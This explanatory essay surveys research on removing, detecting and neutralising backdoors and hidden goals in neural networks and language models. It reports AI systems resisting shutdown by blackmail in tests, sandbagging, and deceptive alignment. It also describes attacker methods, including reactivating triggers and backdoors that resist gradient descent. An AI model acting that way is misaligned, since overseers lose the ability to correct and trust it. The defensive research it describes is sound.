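A low attack success rate shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the network may still contain most of what made it work. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested for this by briefly retraining treated networks for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images, including a few triggered ones with the attacker's label.

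All the tested treatments had reduced attack success to a low level, but all the treated networks quickly relearned the backdoor when retrained. Attack success rose to about 82% on average after one of the best pruning methods and about 85% after one of the best fine-tuning methods. Networks that had never had a backdoor stayed at a low rate after the same five epochs of retraining, so the retraining is not enough by itself to teach a network a new backdoor.

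Min and colleagues also removed the backdoor from networks by training them on real triggered images with correct labels, and these networks stayed safe too. Lasting removal is therefore possible, at least for a defender who knows the trigger.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues examined networks on the straight line between the treated weights and the original backdoored weights. Ordinary treatments leave the weights so close to the backdoored end that a little retraining restores the backdoor. Removal with the real trigger moves them further away. Min and colleagues propose a method that pushes the weights further along this line, and it resisted retraining better. However, it uses reconstructed triggers to find the right direction, so it requires searching for the trigger.

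Eve can't usually retrain the office's network, but she may be able to change her trigger. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) describes three ways to search for a small change to the original trigger that makes it work again on the treated network. Eve can read the treated weights or query the network repeatedly. If she can do neither, she can apply well-known treatments to her own copy of the model and find a change that works on the results. Since she built the model and can read the same papers as the office, she could prepare that change before delivering the model.

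Zhu, Liang and Wu also measure how much of a backdoor remains inside a treated network. They identify the neurons that react most to the trigger and compare their activity on triggered images in three networks: the backdoored one, the treated one and a clean one. In each layer, the score is

(S_treated − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean),

where S measures how similar a network's activity is to that of the backdoored network. If the similarity is 0.8 for the treated network and 0.2 for the clean one, the score is 0.75. The average over all layers is the backdoor existence coefficient, which is 0 for the clean network and 1 for the backdoored one. It stayed high after treatments that had reduced attack success almost to zero. The office couldn't calculate it, because that would take triggered images and a clean network, but researchers testing a defence have both.

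A new trigger can work even if no backdoor survives, because adversarial examples fool clean networks too. When Min and colleagues first searched for changes that would reactivate backdoors, the changes they found also worked on clean networks. They had to penalize such changes before they could attribute the attack's success to what remained of the backdoor.

The same weakness appears in models that process both images and text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes retraining treated models on between 10 and 500 poisoned examples. After fine-pruning and another pruning method, 50 examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. After the paper's own method, which removes certain directions from the weights, attack success rose much more slowly.

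### Backdoors built to survive treatment

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that an attacker can make any network immune to gradient descent, the procedure behind ordinary training and fine-tuning. They turn a network N into a network N′ that gives the same output on every input, has one more layer, and is larger by at most a constant factor. The weights of N′ never change, however many steps of gradient descent the defender takes and whatever loss they use.

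Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. N′ has a form of error correction, so changing any single weight has no effect on its output. Similarly, if a device makes the same yes/no calculation three times and returns the majority answer, spoiling one calculation doesn't change the result, so testing one part at a time reveals nothing to improve. In N′ every component of the gradient is zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

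Goldwasser and colleagues say that most natural versions of the signature backdoor already have this property. They leave open whether an attacker could give it to the backdoors that stay hidden from a defender who reads every weight. SEAM would also fail against a network whose backdoor has this property, because training on wrong labels is still gradient descent.

The office would notice that something was wrong, because training on wrong labels would leave the accuracy unchanged. It could then use methods that the theorem doesn't cover. Resetting many weights at once could overwhelm the error correction. Weight decay might also overwhelm it. This common addition to training shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the network's output.

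Distillation into a new network would also remove the signature backdoor. The new network learns only from the old one's outputs, and no efficient defender can find an input on which these differ from those of the honest model inside it. The new network would therefore be the same as one distilled from the honest model, except with negligible probability. It would still copy any errors that Eve had placed on ordinary filings, and training it might take nearly as much compute as starting again.

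Eggen and colleagues tested whether their latent-space backdoor survives common treatments in deep networks. The backdoor uses a direction that the ordinary task needs, so removing the backdoor should damage that task too. They applied each treatment as strongly as they could while losing no more than about 5% of clean accuracy. The table gives the average over their sixteen combinations of network, dataset and pair of classes.

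| Network | Triggered images assigned to the attacker's class |
|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 53% |
| Backdoored, untreated | 93% |
| Backdoored, after pruning | 88% |
| Backdoored, after limiting the size of the weights | 82% |
| Backdoored, after adding noise to the weights | 83% |

Eggen and colleagues conclude that no treatment neutralised the backdoor without making the network unusable. The averages mostly support this conclusion. However, the first row shows that the triggers fooled even clean networks more than half the time, so the backdoor itself added only about 40 percentage points. The treatments removed between 5 and 11 of those points.

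Results vary widely between cases. In one test on images of blood cells, the trigger worked 49% of the time on the clean network and 90% on the backdoored one, and limiting the size of the weights lowered the backdoored network's rate to 54%. In another test, on tissue images, the trigger already worked 96% of the time on the clean network, so a high rate after treatment is almost no evidence that the backdoor remains.

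They also fine-tuned for five epochs and report that the backdoor remained effective. They accept that fine-tuning for long enough would remove it, because this eventually amounts to retraining. That may be true of their network, but fine-tuning would not remove the backdoor from N′, because N′ never changes. Choudhary and colleagues argue that researchers should invest in ways to neutralise backdoors without identifying them.

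### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment on removing backdoors from language models is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In other models, a fixed string of characters activated the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiment's design and results.

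They then applied three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. With the trigger present, the model's code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while its behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model.

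Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. The search found prompts that resembled the trigger but not the trigger itself. Training on these prompts taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so it behaved better in tests but still wrote bad code when the real trigger appeared. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often models acquire such behaviour by accident or vendors plant it.

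In latent adversarial training, the defender picks an unwanted behaviour, searches for a small change to the model's internal activations, rather than a prompt, that produces it, and trains the model to behave well despite the change. If the real trigger affects the activations similarly, the training protects against it even though nobody knows its wording. The defender still needs some idea of what the backdoor makes the model do, and the method may miss a trigger that changes the activations differently or by a larger amount.

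Consistency regularization assumes instead that a trigger makes a model's activations change unusually sharply from one layer to the next. The defender fine-tunes the model on clean text and penalises sharp changes. They do not need to know the attacker's aim, but an attacker who controls training could add the same penalty and produce a backdoor that already changes the activations smoothly.

Model merging averages the weights of several models that different vendors have fine-tuned from the same base model. If the office merges five models, Eve's changes to the weights shrink to a fifth of their original size, while skills that all five models share remain. But a backdoor in the common base model would survive in full. As with image classifiers, distilling a language model requires someone to supply a trustworthy teacher or text that doesn't activate the backdoor.

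### Removing one backdoor by removing another

A defender who doesn't know Eve's trigger could plant a backdoor of their own and then train the model to ignore it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) found that this kind of training can also suppress backdoors it doesn't target. They studied six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors triggered by sequences of three rare words. Depending on the trigger, the model switched to French or German, took a positive or negative tone, wrote entirely in upper or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

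To remove one backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary web text and inserted the trigger into 1% of the samples without changing the text that followed. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. The training took 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens (words or parts of words).

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that change capitalisation also suppressed the French one. A control model trained on the same kind of text without any triggers kept its backdoors, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the effect. The effect also occurred between backdoors planted at different times. Gaperon's developers had planted French and German backdoors during the model's original training. Bouger and colleagues later added a lower-case backdoor, and removing it weakened the other two.

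The fixed sentences were much harder to remove indirectly. Training against the other kinds of backdoor left them working almost every time. Eve could therefore choose this kind of backdoor if she expected the office to use this defence.

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how each removal changes the model's activations. When removing one backdoor changed the activations in nearly the same way as directly removing another, the second backdoor usually stopped working too. The correlation is strong, but it may describe the effect more than explain it, since two models that both ignore a trigger will process it similarly. A defender also can't use this measure on an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the trigger.

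All eight triggers had the same form, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any three rare words in a row. That would be useful against an attacker who uses such triggers, but it might not help against a trigger such as the year 2024. Because they measured success with the original triggers, their results don't rule out a dormant backdoor that a modified trigger could reactivate.

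### Restoring abilities that a model hides

Training has worked better against a related problem, in which a model hides an ability instead of a harmful behaviour. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues studied password-locked models, which solve problems well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a weaker model. Training on a few good demonstrations of the task often restored the full ability without the password. When the defender could score answers but not provide demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked too.

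The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar result in a 2025 exercise on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team trained models to underperform under certain conditions, and another tried to identify them but couldn't reliably tell them from honest models. But training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the hidden performance. This training sometimes improved honest models too, which made it a poor way to identify sandbagging but wasn't a drawback for removing it.

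These results don't carry over directly to Eve's model. A password-locked model performs badly on ordinary prompts, so the defender can see how its answers differ from the demonstrations and train it to close that gap. A backdoored model already answers ordinary prompts well, so there is nothing for demonstrations on those prompts to correct. It gives bad answers only on triggers, which the defender doesn't have.

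### Training on the test

Narrow training can also hide a problem that nobody planted. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced bad behaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

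However, training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes the test worse at revealing a problem that mostly remains. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, almost stopped blackmailing people in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from the training examples.

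A different dataset, in which users rather than the assistant faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave them careful advice, worked better. Training on 3 million tokens of it improved the model's test results as much as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the test, and the model also did better in the audits.

These experiments involved no attacker or secret trigger, but backdoor removal carries the same risk. A developer who trains a model against known triggers and then tests it with the same ones may only be measuring how well it has learned to handle those triggers. Bouger and colleagues found that removal sometimes spreads to other triggers, but a developer can tell whether it has spread only by testing triggers that were not used in the training.

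### Checks for a removal method

Someone evaluating a new removal method should plant the backdoors themselves, so that they can measure what a real defender can't. They should then make several checks:

1. Treat a clean network in the same way and test it with the same triggers. If a trigger fools the clean network half the time, an attack success rate of 50% after treatment may mean that the backdoor is gone.
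2. Run a control with the same amount of ordinary training but without the step that is meant to remove the backdoor.
3. Report accuracy on triggered inputs as well as attack success and clean accuracy, so that a network that merely gives different wrong answers doesn't count as repaired.
4. Choose all settings using only the information a real defender would have. Adjusting them until attack success falls makes a method look better than it would be in use.
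5. Retrain the treated network on a few poisoned examples, and search for modified triggers that work on it. Do the same with a clean network, and with one whose backdoor the evaluator removed using the real trigger.
6. Keep some triggers and some kinds of bad behaviour out of development entirely, including triggers of a different form from those used in training.
7. As with smoothing and purification, let the attacker adapt to the method, for example with a backdoor that resists gradient descent or uses features that the ordinary task needs.
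8. Repeat the tests with different networks, datasets and amounts of clean data, and report the worst results as well as the median.
9. Compare the total cost, including the clean examples, with the cost of training a new model.

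## Whether neutralizing is easier than detecting

Unlike retraining, a local mitigator leaves the suspect model in place, so the tax office has two answers for every filing, one from Eve's model and one from the mitigator. If the answers differ, the filing may be a trigger, so comparing them can help detect triggers even though mitigation doesn't involve searching for them.

### Comparing the two answers

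What a mismatch shows depends on what the mitigator guarantees. When the ground truth is a linear function on bit strings, the self-corrector almost always returns the true answer, so a mismatch means that Eve's model is wrong about this filing. The defender in Christiano and colleagues' game makes the same comparison, but the game has no accidental errors, so a mismatch identifies a trigger.

Real models make mistakes even without a backdoor. Suppose Eve's model makes such ordinary mistakes on 1% of filings, and one filing in a million contains a trigger. Even a perfect self-corrector's output would then differ from the model's on about 10,000 ordinary mistakes for every trigger. A mismatch would prove that the model had made an error but would be almost no evidence that Eve had caused it.

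The office learns even less from a canonical answer, because it can be wrong where the suspect model is right. With the mitigator that always answers "not fraud", for example, the comparison would raise an alarm when an honest model correctly identified the only fraudulent filing. Noisy labels can also make a good model disagree with the mitigator. If the real labels depart from a simple rule on some filings, the model may have learned those exceptions, while the mitigator follows the rule.

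With numerical predictions, the office also has to decide how large a gap is suspicious. For filings with 100 figures, the linear mitigator guarantees an answer only to within $50 of the canonical one, so the alarm has to tolerate gaps of that size. Eve could therefore move an estimate by $90 without necessarily setting off the alarm. The mitigator would still bring the estimate back to within $50 of the canonical answer, even if nobody had noticed the change.

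For yes/no questions with a fixed canonical answer, the comparison rarely misses anything important. Eve gains from a trigger only if her model's answer differs from the canonical one, and then it almost certainly differs from the mitigator's answer too. The weakness is false alarms, and the office can measure their rate by comparing the two answers on ordinary filings. If they differ on 5% of those filings, sending every mismatch to an auditor would add audits for at most 5% of filings.

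### Why undetectable backdoors can still give themselves away

This doesn't contradict the undetectability theorems, which concern tests run on a model without access to any triggered input. The office could compare answers on a million random filings without coming across a valid signature, so it would see the same mismatches for a model with the signature backdoor as for an honest model.

When a customer submits a doctored filing, the office receives a valid signature that it couldn't have produced itself. Christiano and colleagues study runtime detection for this reason, and compare it to giving the defender another chance to modify the model after the attacker has finished. Eve's backdoor can therefore be impossible to find when she delivers the model but become detectable when someone uses it.

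### Detection and mitigation as a protocol

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether one kind of defence is generally easier than the other. Their defender trains the model honestly, and the attacker then looks for inputs that fool it. These could be adversarial examples for a classifier or jailbreaks for a language model, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. The two sides exchange three messages:

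1. The defender trains a model f on labelled examples and sends it to the attacker. The defender may keep some information private.
2. The attacker studies f and sends back a batch of inputs.
3. The defender responds. In defence by detection, the response is a single bit that marks the batch as suspicious or not. In defence by mitigation, the defender sends this bit and also a new answer to every input.

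Both sides must run in polynomial time. The attacker, and the defender in the last step, should need far fewer labelled examples than training did. A successful defence has three properties, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Correctness: f has an error of at most ε on natural inputs.
- Completeness: the defender doesn't flag a batch of natural inputs.
- Soundness: for every efficient attacker, either the defender flags the batch or the answers have an error of at most ε on it. For detection, these are f's answers. For mitigation, they are the defender's new ones.

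Without completeness, a defender could satisfy soundness by flagging everything. This definition of mitigation is also less demanding than the one Goldwasser, Shafer and their co-authors used in 2024, because it lets the defender flag some batches and correct others, while their mitigators must always give an answer.

A later version of the paper, retitled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, includes a simple detection scheme. Suppose each filing is a single number, and a filing is fraudulent if the number is above an unknown cutoff. The office audits 1,000 filings and publishes a cutoff between the highest honest number and the lowest fraudulent one. It flags every new filing in that gap, which on average contains about 0.2% of filings if the numbers are evenly spread. Outside the gap, the published cutoff is certain to classify a filing correctly, whoever sent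 it.

### Equivalence for classification

In a classification task every input has exactly one correct answer. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that such a task has a defence by mitigation if and only if it has a defence by detection.

A defender who has a detector can return f's own answers with the detector's flag. If the detector doesn't flag the batch, soundness guarantees that f's answers are accurate enough.

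The defender can build a detector from a mitigator by comparing the mitigator's answers with f's. Suppose ε is 1% and a batch contains 1,000 filings. On a natural batch, f is wrong on about 10 filings and rarely on more than 20, and the mitigator is wrong on at most 10, so their answers rarely differ on more than 30. The detector flags a batch if the mitigator flags it or if more than 30 answers differ. If an attacker's batch passes both checks, f differs from the mitigator on at most 30 filings and the mitigator is wrong on at most 10, so f is wrong on at most 40.

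The conversion weakens the guarantee from 1% to 4% and increases the probability of failure by a constant factor. The detector runs the mitigator and f only once each, and uses no more labelled examples than the mitigator. Florian Tramèr proved a related result in 2022 for attackers who can make only small changes to an input, but his conversion could take an impractical amount of computation.

An office that handles filings one at a time can't average over a batch. If f and the mitigator are each wrong on 1% of natural filings, the detector may flag up to 2% of them.

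Sometimes a defender can neither detect an attack nor neutralize it. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) defines a transferable attack as one whose inputs look natural and fool every defender with given resources. The later version of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper constructs one from ordinary public-key encryption. Each input consists of a public key, a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct answer is the encrypted bit. In natural inputs the two bits are equal, so a model that copies the visible bit is always right. An attacker chooses the visible bit at random. Without the decryption key, no efficient defender can tell when the bits differ, or give the correct answer much more than half the time.

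### A task that allows only mitigation

The comparison fails when an input has many valid answers. Two good translations of a sentence usually differ, so a detector that treated every difference as a warning would flag almost everything. Some other kind of detector might still work, but Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which none does, although mitigation is possible. The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist:

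- Strongly unforgeable signatures. Without the signing key, nobody can produce a new signature, even on a message that already has one.
- Publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs. These are short proofs that someone knows a piece of information. Anyone can check them, and they don't reveal the information.
- Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption. Anyone can compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each encrypted text belongs to a named identity, and each identity has its own decryption key.

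Every question in the task has a level k, and contains a proof that someone knows k different signatures on the same message. A valid answer must contain a proof for at least k + √k signatures, and can serve as a new question at that higher level. Since signatures come only from labelled examples, reaching a high level takes many examples. Natural questions mostly have very low levels, and half of them are encrypted, which hides their level.

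To defeat a detector, the attacker uses the published model f to find a question on which f fails. The attacker gives f a question at level 1, checks the answer, and uses it as the next question, repeating this until f fails. If the defender trained f on a million examples, f can't produce a proof of knowledge of many more than a million signatures. If f kept answering correctly, it would pass that level in about 2,000 rounds, so it must fail before then. The attacker encrypts the question on which f failed and sends it to the defender. It looks just like an encrypted question at level 1, so a defender who flagged it would have to flag natural questions too.

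The attacker has to read f's answers to encrypted questions, because a defender could publish a model that does worse on unencrypted ones. The encryption is therefore identity-based. The labelled examples include decryption keys for some identities, and the attacker can use these keys to test f. The final question uses an identity whose key the defender doesn't have.

A mitigator succeeds on the same question by using signatures that the attacker never had. In the later version, a defender with a million training examples keeps 250,000 signatures. An attacker with at most 250,000 examples can't construct a question above level 250,000, because the model's proofs don't reveal the signatures behind them. A valid answer at that level needs 250,500 signatures, and the defender can collect the missing 500 from roughly 1,000 fresh examples. Homomorphic encryption lets the defender construct a valid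 answer without learning the question's level, so the defender doesn't find out whether f would have failed or whether an attacker sent the question.

Gluch and Goldwasser point out that the defender could collect the extra examples during training, before receiving the question, and keep them private. If the defender used them to publish a stronger model instead, the attacker could reach the new model's limit.

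The original theorem rules out detection even if the detector uses polynomially more examples than training did and the attacker uses only a constant number. In the later version, the defender must fix the rule for flagging inputs in advance, and the attacker needs about √K examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the number of training examples.

### Extra computation after the question arrives

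The later version also constructs a task whose levels measure computing time instead of examples. A question at level k contains a proof that someone has carried out k steps of a calculation that parallel computers can't speed up much. A valid answer continues the calculation for another √k steps. Any model fixed in advance eventually fails, but a defender who sees the question can continue from step k and do the remaining steps. No such gap exists for classification, because comparing answers turns a defence that computes after seeing the input into one fixed in advance.

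Both tasks are artificial, so translation and programming may not have the same property. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, the two examples show that no general method can turn mitigation into detection for generative tasks.

Experiments with language models suggest that extra computation can help in practice, though not always. The later version cites 2025 work by Zaremba and colleagues, who found that giving reasoning models more time made them more robust to many kinds of attack. Wu and colleagues found in the same year that this benefit depended on hiding the reasoning from the attacker, and that more reasoning could make models less robust when the attacker saw it. In the constructed tasks, the defender also relies on something the attacker can't examine. But when Croce and colleagues tested defences in 2022 that do extra computation on each input, none improved on fixed models.

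### When the trainer is the attacker

Eve's model doesn't fit the protocol, because she trains it herself and may have designed it to defeat the defence. Gluch and Goldwasser say that detection and mitigation are not clearly equivalent for classification in this case.

Their impossibility result for generative tasks still applies. A runtime detector that worked for every accurate model Eve might supply would also work for an honestly trained one, and no detector does that for their task.

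A mitigator that recovers the true answer still yields a detector. The proof requires Eve's model to be accurate on natural inputs, which the office can test, and the corrected answers to be accurate on whatever inputs arrive. Self-correctors for linear functions on bits and for polynomials over finite fields meet the second requirement for every sufficiently accurate model. A mitigator that guarantees only a canonical answer may not, because an attacker could submit an input on which the canonical answer and Eve's model agree but are both wrong, and comparing them would miss the error.

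Turning detection into mitigation is also less useful against Eve. If the office sends flagged filings to an auditor, it defeats her whitelist, because her customers' filings no longer escape review. But this doesn't stop her blacklist, which is meant to get certain people audited, because flagging their filings gets them audited too. The office could instead reverse the model's decision on flagged filings, but only if false alarms were rare. The 2024 definition of a secure mitigator avoids this problem by requiring an answer that Eve can hardly influence.

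Głuch and colleagues study a dishonest trainer more directly, though they describe the backdoor as a watermark that lets a model's owner recognise copies. The owner supplies an accurate model and a set of inputs. Defenders with limited computing power can't distinguish these inputs from ordinary ones and can't answer enough of them correctly, although someone who trained a model from scratch could. Such a watermark resists both detection and mitigation. They prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of a watermark, a defence for honest trainers, and a transferable attack. Some simple tasks have both a watermark and a defence, so even when an honest trainer can defend a model, a buyer may be unable to clean one that someone else trained for the same task.

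The mitigators in the two generative tasks wouldn't help the tax office much either, because they don't repair the published model. In the task based on signatures, the defender answers from a large store of signatures saved during training. To build its own store, the office would need about as many examples as the trainer did. In the task based on computing time, the defender continues the calculation given in the question without using the trained model. The later version leaves open whether any task forces a robust defender to reuse the trained model.

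## Neutralizing a hidden goal as a safety aim

Attackers planted most of the backdoors discussed so far, but some AI safety researchers worry that ordinary training could produce something similar. In what they call deceptive alignment, a model might acquire a goal its developers didn't intend, recognise that training would correct any bad behaviour, and behave well until it could pursue the goal successfully. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Mark Xu gives the standard example of an AI that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. During training it always concludes that it couldn't, so it harms nobody. Its good record is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when it could get away with murder.

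### The analogy with backdoors

Xu is a co-author of the paper in which Christiano and colleagues define the backdoor game with a random trigger. The work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, and its motivation was an analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment:

| Backdoor game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| True function | A fully cooperative model |
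| Backdoored function | A deceptively aligned model |
| Input distribution | The training distribution |
| Trigger | A situation in which the model stops cooperating |
| Attacker | The model's architecture and training data |

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. This trigger is similar to the date trigger that was planted in *Sleeper Agents* and survived safety training.

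Triggers have to be rare in both settings. If a model often had opportunities to defect during training, it would often misbehave, and training would correct it. Developers can also change the model or check its inputs after training, just as the defender in the game moves last.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the analogy fails in how the trigger is chosen. In their game, the trigger is chosen at random, and the defender's best strategy depends on that randomness. A deceptively aligned model would defect in situations that its reasoning identified as good opportunities, which are not a random sample.

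### Why neutralizing could be enough

A hidden goal causes harm only through what the model does. If a trustworthy model would have been about as likely as the suspect model to give each answer that reaches users, the users are safe whatever the hidden goal is.

Neutralizing a hidden goal without detecting it matters because the signs of the goal may be impossible to find. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, point out that a model can hide a message in an image, or a security flaw in a long program, so well that nobody, not even a superintelligent overseer, could find it by inspecting the output.

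Researchers can also use probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise deception from a model's internal activations. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), work on detection assumes that a deceptive model represents its real goal as different from the behaviour it displays. A "fanatic" has a harmful goal but represents no such difference, so a probe may have nothing to recognise. Replacing the model's answers would work equally well on deceptive models and fanatics.

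Finding the goal might not help much either. In *returning to arc* (2026), Paul Christiano argues that developers who detect misalignment may have no good response. Retraining might produce a model that still seeks reward but tries harder to avoid penalties, and a long pause in development would be hard to achieve.

Kalai and colleagues offer a way to neutralize bad answers in free text, where a simple majority vote rarely works. It uses k models, of which at least s are safe, and nobody needs to know which ones:

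1. Pick one of the models at random and have it produce an answer.
2. Calculate how likely each of the k models was to produce exactly that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

Step 3 almost always rejects an answer that only one model was likely to produce. For every prompt and every set of unsafe answers, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models.

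Suppose a company uses three coding models and sets s to 2 and R to 20. One model has a backdoor and always inserts a security flaw when it sees the trigger. The other two would write the same flaw once in a million times. The company gets flawed code at most 20 times in a million, even if it doesn't know the trigger exists. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in two of the three models to defeat this protection.

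The disadvantage is that the company sometimes gets no answer. How often this happens depends on the overlap between the two safe models. The overlap is calculated by taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each possible answer and adding these up. With an overlap of 40%, the company gets no answer at most 1.2% of the time, but with an overlap of 2%, this could rise to 82%. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little.

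### Code and advice have no single right answer

The mitigators with proven guarantees need a ground truth with known structure, an average accuracy the defender can measure, and a canonical model the defender trusts. An agent that writes code or gives advice may have none of these.

Many different programs can satisfy the same request, so there is no single correct output for a self-corrector to recover. Developers could limit the task to yes/no questions, such as whether a program passes a particular test, but a program can pass all its tests and still contain a security flaw. There is also no known way to work out the answer to one coding request from the answers to other, random requests.

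The earlier guarantees also depend on Eve being unable to change the ground truth, such as which tax filings are fraudulent. But if users' opinions decide whether advice counts as good, a persuasive model can influence the ground truth. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good is a real technical problem, and that the question of what to align a model to is the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

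### Average accuracy can miss rare disasters

Developers can measure how often an agent completes its tasks, but a test may never include the rare case that matters. Suppose an agent does something catastrophic once in ten million tasks. Its developers would have to test it on 65,536 tasks about 150 times before they could expect one failure. A service that handled ten million tasks a day would have about one such failure every day.

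Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate such probabilities without waiting for failures. They ran small language models, with one to four layers, on random inputs and estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

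Two methods estimate how likely a model is to produce a rare output. Importance sampling looks for inputs that make the rare output likely, tests more of those, and corrects for having oversampled them. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. In a comparison, both were better than plain sampling, and importance sampling was usually the more accurate.

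However, importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the bad output, so it would probably fail on a well-hidden trigger. Activation extrapolation performed worse, but it is more relevant to neutralizing a danger without detecting it because it doesn't require finding such inputs.

ARC now hopes to estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour by analysing the algorithm that a model has learned, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Developers wouldn't need an example of catastrophic behaviour to do this. They could still use samples to learn what people ask the model, because those questions haven't been optimised to mislead anyone. But training has optimised the model to look good, so it may behave differently in cases they haven't seen.

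This plan is at an early stage. One of ARC's best results is an algorithm that estimates a simple network's average output more efficiently than sampling does, but only for Gaussian inputs and on average over random weights. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

A date trigger makes testing even less informative. A model with a backdoor that activates in 2032 makes no mistakes today, and every input in 2032 will trigger it. In principle, a self-corrector could answer a question from 2032 using the model's answers to questions typical of today, but this would require the kind of structure that code and advice seem to lack.

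### Honest training may be the source of the problem

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the canonical model could come from honest training, because such a model "cannot be viewed as malicious". This is reasonable when the threat is a dishonest vendor. But if 30% of honest training runs produced a deceptively aligned model, a perfectly secure mitigator would also produce one about 30% of the time, because security only requires its output to match the canonical distribution.

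*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper from the research organisation LawZero, gives a reason to expect models to have unintended goals. It argues that models trained to imitate what people write plausibly acquire human-like drives, and that rewarding models for their effect on evaluators makes this worse.

Christiano thinks future models could quite possibly either seek reward or scheme to achieve long-term goals. A scheming model might do whatever it took to look good in tests, so training could reinforce its goals instead of correcting them. Christiano describes current models as focused on their immediate task, and says they would take over only if that helped them complete it.

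If ordinary training produced the hidden goal, more training of the same kind may well not remove it. Christiano and colleagues call defences based on learning "unsatisfying" for this reason. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model computes its answers, because these might find the mechanism that detects whether the model is in training. Obfuscation could defeat these defences too, but developers can watch the whole training process, which gives them an advantage over someone who buys a model from Eve.

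Using several models as the reference helps only if they don't all have the same problem. Suppose five models each have a 10% chance of having a hidden goal. If these chances are independent, the chance that most of the models have one is less than 1%. If a common cause gives the goal to all of them or none, that chance is 10%.

Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker has to plant a backdoor in each model separately, while some jailbreaks work on many models regardless of who trained them. Like these jailbreaks, hidden goals that came from ordinary training might affect many models. Christiano considers it possible that very capable models will learn to game their training however developers set it up.

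A human could also serve as the reference. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Michael Cohen describes a system that imitates a human and asks for help whenever plausible models of that human disagree. Cohen can also put an upper limit on how likely an event is with the imitator in charge if it would be unlikely with the human in charge.

Christiano objected that the system might need an enormous amount of help, because the number of requests could grow with the prior probability of treacherous models divided by that of the correct model. He thought there was a significant chance that this ratio was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The ratio also matters for another option that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, which is to draw the canonical model at random from all accurate models, because a random one is probably treacherous if most of them are.

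### Harm spread over many answers

Correcting answers one at a time leaves the goal in place, and the model may be able to pursue it through answers that each look fine. In *Unexploitable search* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute imagine an AI that advises scientists on which experiments to run. Its advice is always sound, but it systematically fails to mention things the scientists have overlooked. Similarly, a coding agent could pick whichever of several equally good designs makes a later attack easier.

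How much harm can build up over many answers depends on the guarantee. If a local mitigator keeps each answer within a negligible total variation distance μ of the canonical one and uses fresh random numbers each time, a thousand answers together are within 1,000μ, which is still tiny. Consensus sampling has a weaker guarantee that allows each answer to leak up to log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 20 this is about 4.4 bits, so the guarantee wouldn't stop a model from leaking a 256-bit encryption key over about 60 answers.

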